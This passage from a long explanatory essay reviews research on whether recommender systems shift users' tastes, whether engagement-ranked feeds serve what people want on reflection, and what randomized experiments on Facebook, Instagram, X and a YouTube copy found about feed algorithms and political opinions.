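For example, a reader's score for thrillers might rise above her normal range, return to it for three periods with scores of 8, 7 and 5, and then fall below it. Her Barrier-to-Exit would be 20, the sum of those three scores. If she had spent only the first of those periods within the range before falling below it, her Barrier-to-Exit would be 8.

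Rystrøm found that Barrier-to-Exit grew by about 1.8% a year, which compounds to roughly 43% over 20 years. The statistical model accounted for differences between users, differences between book categories, and the number of ratings each person gave during the period measured.

The sample is the main problem. The dataset contains ratings from about 15 million people, but only about 350,000 had rated more than 20 books, and only about 50,000, or around one in 300, had a change of preference that the measure could detect. Those 50,000 were unusually keen reviewers. The measure also cannot be calculated for anyone who never moved from high to low. If Amazon's recommendations had trapped some readers completely in one genre, those readers would be missing from the results.

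It is also unclear how closely the ratings and recommendations are linked. On MovieLens, for which Rakova and Chowdhury designed the measure, users rate films to get better suggestions. On Amazon, people mostly rate books to help other shoppers, and the recommender probably learns more from what they browse and buy. The data include neither what Amazon recommended nor a comparison group of readers who received no recommendations. A change in who reviews books, or in which books are on sale, might produce the same trend. The long-run growth rate is also less certain because the early years have very few observations. Rystrøm says that the study found no "smoking gun" for manipulation.

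Rystrøm also discusses a 2014 study with a different result. Tien Nguyen and colleagues found that the films MovieLens showed its users became slightly less diverse over time, but the narrowing was smaller for people who followed the recommendations than for people who ignored them. People chose whether to follow the recommendations, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that following recommendations always narrows what people see.

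### Which tastes should judge the result?

If a recommender does change someone's tastes, it is unclear how to decide whether the change was good for them. In the ten-round example, the user starts out clicking on B 30% of the time. Ten rounds of B are worth 3 clicks by her starting tastes and 8 by her final tastes, while ten rounds of A are worth 5 by either. Which system served her better therefore depends on which tastes are used as the standard, and both sets are her own.

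*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes how engineers can estimate, before launching a recommender, how it would change users' tastes. The researchers train a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model infers a user's tastes from those records, predicts the next choice, adds it to the record and repeats the process. This simulates how the user's tastes would develop under a recommender that nobody has used yet. The method depends on an assumption about how tastes lead to choices, which the researchers acknowledge would be hard to get right for real people.

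The next step is to score each recommender by three sets of tastes: those users have at each moment while using the system, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. Carroll and colleagues call the changes under random recommendations "natural" shifts. A recommender that scores well only by the tastes it has produced deserves a closer look. Engineers can also train a system to do well on all three scores, which penalises it for pulling people away from their starting or "natural" tastes. The table gives average scores over 1,000 simulated runs. A higher score means that the items users chose suited that set of tastes better.

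| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | "Natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that planned ahead for engagement alone made the best recommendations when judged by the tastes it had produced in users, but those recommendations had no value when judged by the tastes users started with. The system that looked only one step ahead also shifted users' tastes, though less. Even without planning ahead, a system can change people's tastes by repeatedly showing them more of what they last chose.

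All of these users were simulated. The researchers chose a setting in which changing users' tastes would raise engagement, by making people with certain tastes more predictable and therefore easier to please. The scores show that the method can detect and reduce shifts in such a setting, but they don't measure how large the shifts are on any real platform. The fall in engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe it as slight, but a company would be unlikely to accept it without some outside pressure.

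Each of the three standards has a weakness. Judging a system by the tastes people end up with is too lenient, because a system that completely rewrote someone's preferences would score perfectly as long as the person stayed engaged. Judging it by the tastes they started with is too strict, because it counts every new taste they acquire as a loss. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics on her own, but whose recommender still shows her very little of it because it relies on an old model of her preferences. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues also reject a person's initial state as a baseline, because people change anyway and many changes are good for them, such as becoming better informed by reading the news.

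The "natural" standard is meant to allow for ordinary change. Ideally, it would describe how someone's tastes would develop if they knew about everything available and could choose freely. Random recommendations only roughly approximate this. If a catalogue is mostly pop music, a random selection from it will be too, and this will shape the listener's "natural" tastes. Natural changes are also not necessarily good. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat the standard only as a way to find changes that need a closer look, and accept that it will sometimes flag harmless ones.

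They add the three scores together, which makes the result less dependent on any one bad standard, but the choice of weights is a value judgement. In their simulation, the result is fairly robust to that choice. The system trained on all three scores beats the one trained for engagement alone unless the score for users' current tastes is weighted more than five times as heavily as each of the others. If the scores were closer, the result would depend more on the weights.

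The scores also leave out what the new taste is for. Topic B could be opera or videos of people gambling, and the clicks would be the same. Most people would be glad to have been introduced to opera, and many would be sorry to have acquired a taste for gambling videos. Christman's account of autonomy suggests asking about the process instead of comparing the tastes before and after. The user should be told that the system kept showing her B, which she mostly skipped, because it predicted she would give in, and then asked whether she would have resisted if she had known. If B is opera, she might not mind. But she would be answering as someone who already likes B, so it would be better to ask her before the first round.

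## Do feeds ranked by engagement show people what they want on reflection?

A feed can leave someone's tastes unchanged and still serve her badly, because people often want incompatible things. Nora, who opened a video app intending to watch for ten minutes and closed it two hours later, wanted to watch each new video as it appeared, but she may also have wanted to be asleep by eleven. Her reflective preference, meaning what she would want after considering her goals, might be to watch for less time, to watch different videos, or to do exactly what she did.

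### Two selves in one session

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of the conflict between what users engage with and what they want on reflection. It compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

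In the model, each user has two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the person's actual preferences. Four quantities describe a session:

- The value, v̄, is what an average item is worth to system 2 while it is still interested.
- The outside option, W, is what system 2 would gain by spending the same time on something else.
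- The span, q, is the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more.
- The moreishness, p, is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. If it does, the person goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to stop.

System 2 stays interested for 1/(1−q) items on average, and gains v̄ − W from each. After that, further items are worth nothing to it, but the person can leave only when an item fails to tempt system 1. This adds p/(1−p) items on average, each of which costs W in lost time. The averages for a whole session are therefore:

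Items watched = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

Net value = (v̄ − W)/(1−q) − W·p/(1−p)

Suppose a video is worth 3 points to Nora while she is interested, and the same time spent on something else is worth 1. The table shows what happens as the app changes its selection.

| Feed | Span (q) | Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Net value to Nora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
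| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| Harder still to stop | 0.8 | 10/11 | 15 | 0 |

If Nora watches twice as many videos, the value of the evening to her can double or halve, and a company that measures only viewing cannot tell which. System 2 also decides whether to open the app. If moreishness rises above 10/11, the expected value of a visit becomes negative and Nora stays away. As moreishness increased, the company would see her viewing climb steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only moreishness, the level that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net value.

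The company in the model aims only to improve its users' welfare, but it fails because it assumes that people watch what they want to watch. A real company that also earns money from viewing time has another reason to make the same mistake.

Temptation isn't always bad in the model, because moreish content may also be more valuable. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement gives users nearly as much value as possible. Sessions can also be too long without any temptation, as when someone has to watch a long series of instructional videos because the platform didn't show her the short one that would have answered her question.

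The model assumes that people can predict how much they will get out of a visit, and that using an app today does not increase the desire to use it tomorrow. Experiments cast doubt on both assumptions. The model also assumes that system 2 preferences should take priority, but whether they should is a philosophical question.

### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter to find out whether its feed matched what users said they wanted (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025). In February 2023, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, and also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in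 random order and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it.

They rated the engagement-ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones. Researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small. Among political tweets, they rated the engagement-ranked ones 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking. The extra time therefore came with little or no gain in what people said they valued, as with Nora's harder-to-stop feeds.

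The political tweets may have scored badly because of their tone. Engagement ranking selected tweets that expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. It also selected more tweets hostile to the reader's political opponents.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed by re-ranking each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's answers and keeping the top ten. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-ranked one, more happiness, and less partisan and hostile material. But it was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Participants apparently objected to attacks on their own group more than to attacks in general.

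People may therefore prefer their own political side on reflection as well as on impulse. A feed that follows their considered preferences could support their autonomy and still be worse for public debate. In a further simulation, the researchers put the less hostile tweets first when a person had rated several equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

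The simulated feed could draw on only about 20 tweets, half of which the engagement ranking had picked. With a whole platform to choose from, it might have found civil posts that readers would welcome from political opponents. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The algorithm had indirectly influenced the chronological feed too, because past recommendations had affected whom people followed.

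### Paying people to use their phones less

People can say they would rather see fewer angry tweets without giving anything up. In *Digital Addiction*, the phone-limit experiment that Brown cites, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested whether people would give something up to change their habits. In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers randomly assigned two treatments, independently of each other.

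One was a bonus of $2.50 for every hour by which people cut their use, paid for three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for the first three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less for the next three. Using the apps less had weakened the desire to use them, which is evidence that their use is habit-forming.

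In the other treatment, people could set limits on their own app use. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. Someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to pay for them. People also slightly underestimated how much they would use the apps in the coming weeks, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use.

The well-known estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use comes from a model fitted to these results. Limits reduce use by 22 minutes a day, but lower use today also weakens the habit, which reduces use tomorrow. With this effect included, the model predicts that use eventually falls by 48 minutes a day, or 31% of the original total. The calculation assumes that demand changes linearly with price, that habits fade at a constant rate, and that limits eliminate self-control problems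 completely. If limits eliminate only some of these problems, the true figure is higher.

Individuals differed widely from the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. The participants were volunteers, the experiment took place early in the pandemic, and short videos have since become far more common. The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, so a limit feature that people had to find in a settings menu would probably have had less effect.

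None of this measures the effect of ranking, because the experiment changed how long people used the apps but did not change their feeds. Engagement ranking may account for some of the 48 minutes, but so may notifications, friends' messages or boredom, and part of the total was spent in web browsers. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different feeds and compare how strict the limits they chose were.

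### Using an app and wishing it away

A time limit helps people who struggle with self-restraint, but it does little for people who use an app because everyone they know is on it. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment on the second problem. They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to deactivate an account for four weeks, and told them their answers could determine whether they received a real offer.

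Bursztyn and colleagues found that TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to deactivate their accounts if other students kept using the platform, and Instagram users wanted $47. If the deactivation included everyone taking part at their university, the average TikTok user was instead willing to pay $24 for it to happen, and the average Instagram user $6. The researchers call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do, though they would prefer that it didn't exist. Among users who wanted a shared deactivation, the most common main reason for staying was fear of missing out, given by 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok.

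The size of the trap is uncertain. About 60% of TikTok users placed a negative value on the platform when asked about the shared deactivation, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%. Some students may have wanted a month's break with their friends without wanting the app to disappear. Older people, who arrange less of their social life on these platforms, may answer differently.

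A student who checks Instagram to find out where her friends are meeting may be doing so for a reason she fully accepts, not from a lapse of self-control. A feed that showed her exactly what she wants on reflection might make her time there more pleasant, but she could still wish that everyone on campus would log off.

### The case for trusting what people do

Companies have reasons to rank by engagement besides advertising revenue. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. People generally spend more time on things that matter to them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* cites studies in which people given a chronological feed used the platform less and went back to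 the engagement-ranked feed when they could.

This is good evidence that many people find engagement-ranked feeds worth having. Allcott and colleagues agree that people can overuse a product and still benefit from it. In their 2026 brief, they put the loss to American users from poor self-control at about $20 billion a year, while estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

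But people will keep returning to a feed that is much worse than it could be. In the table, Nora keeps opening the harder-to-stop feed because it is still worth 5 points to her, even though the original was worth 10. People leaving a chronological feed is even weaker evidence of what they want on reflection, since such feeds can contain more spam and abuse. They may only prefer engagement ranking to a poor alternative.

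Another objection is that stated wishes are often aspirational. People say they want serious news but then watch funny videos, and perhaps the videos are what they want. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with low-quality posts. When asked to build a better feed, these participants chose more reliable sources and found the result more satisfying than a feed designed to maximise engagement.

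However, participants were building the feed for an invented person. Kim and colleagues chose this method so that participants would be less likely to give answers just to look good, but people may choose worthier reading for a stranger than they themselves would enjoy after work. The study also excluded people who showed no gap between their words and their behaviour, so we cannot tell from it how common the gap is.

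Leisure also needs no justification. People can choose silly videos on reflection and watch documentaries on impulse. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, value to system 2 can consist entirely of fun. If Nora has decided to spend a lazy evening watching videos of falling dogs, a company that showed her lectures instead because they are good for her would be substituting its own preferences for hers.

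### Telling a lapse from a preference

People's choices about their future use of an app can distinguish a lapse from a preference, while the total time they spend on it can't. Allcott and colleagues suggest calling a feature addictive if people would rather not have it when they choose in advance, even though they use it in the moment. A feature that is merely engaging makes people want to allow themselves more time in future. Suppose an app adds a feature and viewing rises by 20 minutes a day. If users then loosen the limits they set for next week, they probably like the feature, but if they tighten them, the extra viewing is probably a lapse.

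A short delay can provide similar evidence. Some participants in the limit experiment could extend a limit immediately, others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and some couldn't extend it at all. If temptation fades quickly, someone who still wants more Instagram after a two-minute wait is more likely to have a settled preference for it, while someone who asks for an extension but leaves during the wait probably doesn't.

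Researchers can also survey users at the end of sessions of different lengths, as Kleinberg and colleagues suggest. In their model, sessions above a certain length become more valuable the longer they last if span exceeds moreishness, and less valuable if moreishness exceeds span. In Nora's harder-to-stop feed, the turning point would be at about 25 videos. A platform could look for this pattern with a modest number of survey answers.

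Each of these methods favours the user's judgment at a particular moment. When Nora sets a limit at breakfast, she does not know that she will have a terrible day, which may give her a good reason to exceed the limit that evening. Her regret the next morning may come more from tiredness than from a considered view of the videos. Making limits impossible to override may therefore prevent reasonable changes of mind, but limits do little if users can dismiss them with a tap.

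Evidence from several moments is more convincing. If Nora sets a limit in the morning, does not want to extend it after a pause in the evening, and sets the same limit again the next day, there is little reason to think she really wanted the longer evening. The limit experiment came close to this. Most participants kept their limits for 12 weeks, even though they had experienced living with them and could have changed them for the following day. Merely aspirational limits would probably not have lasted so long.

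### Ranking by something other than engagement

Companies have known for years that what people engage with can differ from what they say they like. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* quotes this and argues that platforms should optimise for "long-term user value" instead of short-term engagement.

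One way to show people what they want on reflection is to rank posts using surveys. A platform asks a small share of users whether particular posts were worth their time, trains a model to predict how other users would answer about other posts, and adds the prediction to each post's score. The ranking can still be personalised and use clicks and viewing time where they help predict the answers. According to the Institute, research has found that combining survey and engagement signals makes users more satisfied. Platforms can also rank by quality, for instance by penalising insults, or by "bridging", which favours posts that people in opposing groups approve of. These last two methods depend less on what an individual user wants, because someone has to decide that civility or agreement across groups is worth promoting.

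Another approach is to infer people's goals from when they return. Milli and colleagues describe a proposed "System 2 recommender" that uses return visits to judge whether earlier recommendations served someone's considered preferences. This fits the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which system 2 decides whether to open the app. It is less convincing if people return out of habit, as the bonus experiment suggests, or for fear of missing out, as many students reported. A system that optimizes for return visits could then strengthen a habit or fear that its users would like to escape.

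Studies published in 2026 suggest that alternatives to engagement ranking can satisfy users, but that it matters how researchers find out what people want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers interviewed participants about what they wanted and used the answers to produce a feed. Participants preferred this feed to a baseline feed 48% of the time, and preferred the baseline 29% of the time. Among participants who instead configured a feed by hand, the split was 33% to 28%, too close to show a real preference. People may not have a ready list of what they want. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) therefore distinguishes stated preferences, which people can give on demand, from reflective ones, which they work out over time.

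Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a two-month experiment with an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological feed and a third feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content without spoiling people's enjoyment of the platform. This suggests that at least some toxic posts add little to people's enjoyment of a feed, even if they attract many reactions.

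Outsiders know much less about the results when large platforms try such methods themselves. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* finds that using surveys in ranking is "far from pervasive", partly because answers are inconsistent and frequent questions annoy people. Pinterest surveys users about qualities such as "inspiration" and uses the answers to evaluate new models before launch. The dating app Hinge asks people how their dates went. These examples describe what the companies measure but include no figures on whether users ended up better off.

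*Better Feeds* calls on platforms to publish how they measure long-term value and the targets they use to judge their product teams. It also calls for continuous "holdout" experiments, in which some users receive no design changes for at least 12 months, with public results and independent audits. Short tests can mislead, as Facebook's experience with extra notifications showed. According to the Institute, most platforms don't run holdouts for longer than three months, so many may not know the long-term effects of their rankings.

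## Do feed algorithms change political opinions?

Researchers have tested the effect of feeds on political opinions more directly than their effect on tastes, by randomly assigning thousands of users to different feeds and then surveying them. The results seem to conflict. On Facebook and Instagram, replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one had no measurable effect on political attitudes. On X, turning the ranked feed on moved some opinions to the right, but turning it off did not move opinions back.

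Most of these experiments also measured affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards supporters of the other party. This hostility can change independently of people's views on policy.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

In August 2020, Facebook and Instagram users in the United States saw invitations at the top of their feeds to join a study by academics and Meta, which owns both platforms. The researchers gave a random group of participants a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December, while the others kept the ranked feed. The political scientist Andrew Guess and his co-authors published the results in *Science* in 2023.

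The chronological group spent much less time on the two platforms and more on TikTok and YouTube, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). On Facebook, 48.1% of the content they saw came from like-minded sources, compared with 53.7% in the ranked feed. Their exposure to uncivil content there fell by almost half, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds. The two groups still did not differ measurably in affective polarisation, polarisation on issues, knowledge of the election or turnout. The experiment was large enough to detect an average change in affective polarisation as small as about 0.03 standard deviations.

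Two other experiments in the same project also found no measurable effect on attitudes. One removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, and the other cut content from like-minded sources by about a third.

The ranking may have no effect on attitudes, but there are other possible explanations for these results. Three months may be too short to change opinions, and people may be less willing to change their minds during an election campaign. The participants' friends also still had ranked feeds, which influenced the posts those friends shared.

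Around the start of November 2020, Meta made 63 temporary "break glass" changes to Facebook's feed to reduce the spread of untrustworthy news about the election. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi, Przemek Grabowicz and their co-authors objected that the study overlapped with these changes and did not account for them. They estimated that the changed algorithm cut views of misinformation by at least 24%, according to University College Dublin's *New eLetter in Science questions Meta-funded study* (2024).

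Guess and his co-authors stand by their results. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because Meta has not published the full list of changes. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the 63 changes, using a leaked memo that Jackson helped write for the congressional committee on the January 6 attack. Meta withdrew several of these 12 at the end of November or in early December, before the experiment ended.

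The comparison between the two groups is still sound because users were randomly assigned to their feeds. But for part of the study, the ranked feed showed less untrustworthy content than usual, so the finding that a chronological feed contains more untrustworthy sources than a ranked one may not hold in normal times. The objection is weaker against the finding on attitudes, because the critics estimated only what people saw. Facebook's ordinary ranking might still affect attitudes in a way that the emergency version did not.

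### Switching the algorithm on and off on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did not need the company's cooperation, because X lets users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers first asked 4,965 active American users which feed they normally used, and 76% said the ranked feed, which is the default. They then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023.

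Roughly half of the participants therefore had to switch feeds. The researchers compared them with people who had started on the same feed and stayed there, which amounts to two experiments, one in which people gained the algorithm and one in which they lost it. The table shows the main results in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. These intervals show the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

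| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |

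Switching the algorithm off had no effects distinguishable from zero. The effects of switching it on were distinguishable from zero, but the estimates are imprecise because only 1,206 participants started on the chronological feed and about half of them switched. The estimated effect on views of the Trump investigations was 5.5 points, or 33 people in a group of 600, but the true effect could be under one point or about ten.

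Testing many questions also makes it more likely that some will show an effect by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Partisanship and affective polarisation did not change in either experiment. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to be sure.

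About 85% of participants said they stayed on their assigned feed always or most of the time, and a browser extension that some participants ran showed 89% of them on the assigned feed. The researchers analysed everyone by assigned feed, which keeps the groups comparable but slightly dilutes the effect. Estimates for those who complied were very similar.

The small number of people who gained the algorithm does not explain the asymmetry. If losing the algorithm undid the effect of gaining it, people who lost it should have moved about 0.12 standard deviations in the liberal direction. They instead moved 0.02 in the conservative direction, with a margin of error of only about 0.04 because their group was three times as large.

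### Accounts that stay after the algorithm has gone

The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. They used the browser extension to save the first 100 posts each participant would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts was almost the same in both. The ranked feed also had more posts from political activists (27.3% against 21.5%) and far fewer from news organisations (11.3% against 26.7%).

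People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would keep appearing in the chronological feed after the algorithm was switched off. The researchers found that conservative accounts' share of posts was nine percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had been using the ranked feed than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who has used the ranked feed for years has probably already followed the accounts it promotes, and will still be following them after switching it off.

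This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the shift in opinions. Only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed shared their account names. Of those who switched, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed, a difference of about ten people. More people than that changed their answer about Zelensky, so new follows are unlikely to explain all of the shift.

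The experiment also compared people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study with people who had not, rather than switching the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but people who choose a chronological feed may also care more about control, or react differently to what they see, in ways the survey did not record. A cleaner test would give the ranked feed to people who have never used it, take it away from a random half of them after seven weeks, and survey everyone again later.

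### Moving only the hostile posts

Switching to a different feed changes many things at once, whereas *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025) tested a single change. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that intercepted the ranked feed on X and used a language model to check each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic expression, such as support for political violence or opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four counted as hostile.

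The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them to another group's feed. Each group had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the study. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reports that those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (interval 0.2 to 4.1), while those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (interval 0.2 to 4.8).

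In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about five points less anger on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more reported about five points more. These differences had disappeared by the final survey. Changing the feed had no measurable effect on how much people used X or how often they shared and liked posts.

Piccardi and colleagues compare the shift of about two degrees to three years of growth in hostility between American parties. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi told Science Media Centre Spain that such a shift "might look small" but is meaningful in this field. The comparison helps convey the size of the effect, but the growth in hostility has lasted for years, whereas the researchers measured the effect only up to the day after the experiment. If the effect fades within a week, a platform would have to keep the hostile posts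 down permanently to preserve the benefit.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

YouTube has a reputation for leading viewers to ever more extreme videos. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether its recommendations change opinions. They built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos and recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, participants chose the next from a list of four. Depending on the participant's group, two or three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched. Participants watched up to five videos and spent an average of 23 minutes on the site.

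Across three such experiments, the more slanted list changed what people watched but had no consistent effect on their opinions. The researchers measured opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. A shift of 0.04 would result if 16% of people moved one step on every five-point question. Two groups in one experiment became slightly more conservative, by 0.03 and 0.05. A fourth experiment used fixed sequences of videos on the minimum wage and found no difference in effect between sequences that grew more extreme and those that did not.

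The videos themselves could persuade people. Moderates who first watched a conservative video and then received slanted recommendations ended up with slightly more conservative opinions than moderates who started with a liberal one. This suggests that the experiment could have detected a large effect of the recommendations if there had been one.

But the slanted list was a weak treatment. It raised the share of videos from a viewer's own side by six percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Each person made only four choices, so the increase was less than half a video per person. The experiments are good evidence that one sitting with a slanted recommender does not radicalise many people. They can't show what happens after a year of it, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The recommendations also weren't based on each person's viewing history, unlike those on the real site.

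### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change | Duration | Hostility to the other party | Opinions on issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Algorithm removed | Three months | No measurable effect | No measurable effect |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm removed | Seven weeks | No measurable effect | No measurable effect |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm added | Seven weeks | No measurable effect | Conservative shift of 0.12 standard deviations |
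| X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved down or added | One week | About two degrees less or more | Not a main outcome |
| Copy of YouTube, 2021–2024 | Recommendations more slanted | About 23 minutes | No consistent effect | No consistent effect |

The results in the table conflict less than the headlines suggest. Removing the algorithm had no measurable effect on attitudes on Facebook, Instagram or X. The Meta experiment had no group of people new to the algorithm, so it could not test whether Facebook's ranking had influenced users in earlier years. The X experiment shows that a platform's algorithm can influence opinions even when removing it has no apparent effect, but it does not show that this happened on Facebook.

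Some opinions are also easier to move than others. Party loyalty and dislike of the other party build up over many years, and most Americans have long had a view on gun control, whereas the investigations of Trump were news in the summer of 2023. Slanted search results likewise had their largest effects on people who knew little about the candidates.

Hostility between parties changed only in the reranking experiment, which targeted hostile posts far more selectively and cut the number people saw by 91%. By contrast, switching between X's two feeds changes the political mix by a few percentage points, and a chronological feed still includes any hostile posts from accounts the user follows. The reranking experiment also included only Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political, and they may react more strongly than the average user.

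The 0.12 figure also describes only one algorithm in one summer, so it can't be applied to feeds in general. About half the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political, whereas politics and news are a small part of what people see on Facebook. X's ranking favoured conservative posts in 2023, and a platform with a different owner or formula might favour liberal posts or neither.

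Like other experiments on individuals, all of these may miss changes in public debate as a whole. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) looked for such changes by fitting a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022, then simulating a chronological feed for everyone. The simulated users spread their attention over more sources, and the audiences of different groups of sources overlapped more. The model contains no opinions, so it can't show whether anyone would have changed their mind, but it illustrates how a feed could reorganise a debate without any effect that a survey of individuals would detect.

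### What a change of opinion says about autonomy

People can change their opinions without losing autonomy, as they do when reading a newspaper changes their minds. The direction of the shift doesn't determine whether autonomy was lost either. Readers alarmed by the rightward shift found on X can ask whether an equal shift to the left would alarm them as much.

Two users might both lose confidence in Zelensky over the summer, one after following a reporter who documents corruption in the Ukrainian government and checking a few of the claims, the other after scrolling past a hundred angry posts repeating a false story. Both would give the same answer in the survey, but only the first would have responded to good reasons. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure what people learned as well as their opinions, for instance by asking factual questions about the war.

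The Meta project measured participants' knowledge, and its results suggest that less algorithmic curation does not necessarily leave people better informed. The chronological feed on Facebook contained more content from untrustworthy sources, and participants whose feeds contained no reshared posts knew less about the news. On X, however, the chronological feed had more than twice as many posts from news organisations as the ranked one.

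Whether people can notice the influence also matters. In the reranking experiment, 74% of participants said afterwards that the extension had not affected their experience of X, although moving posts had shifted many of their feelings. These participants had agreed to take part in a study, but ordinary users get no notice when a company changes its weights. If the change favours one political side without their knowing, they can't allow for it as they would with a newspaper whose politics they know.

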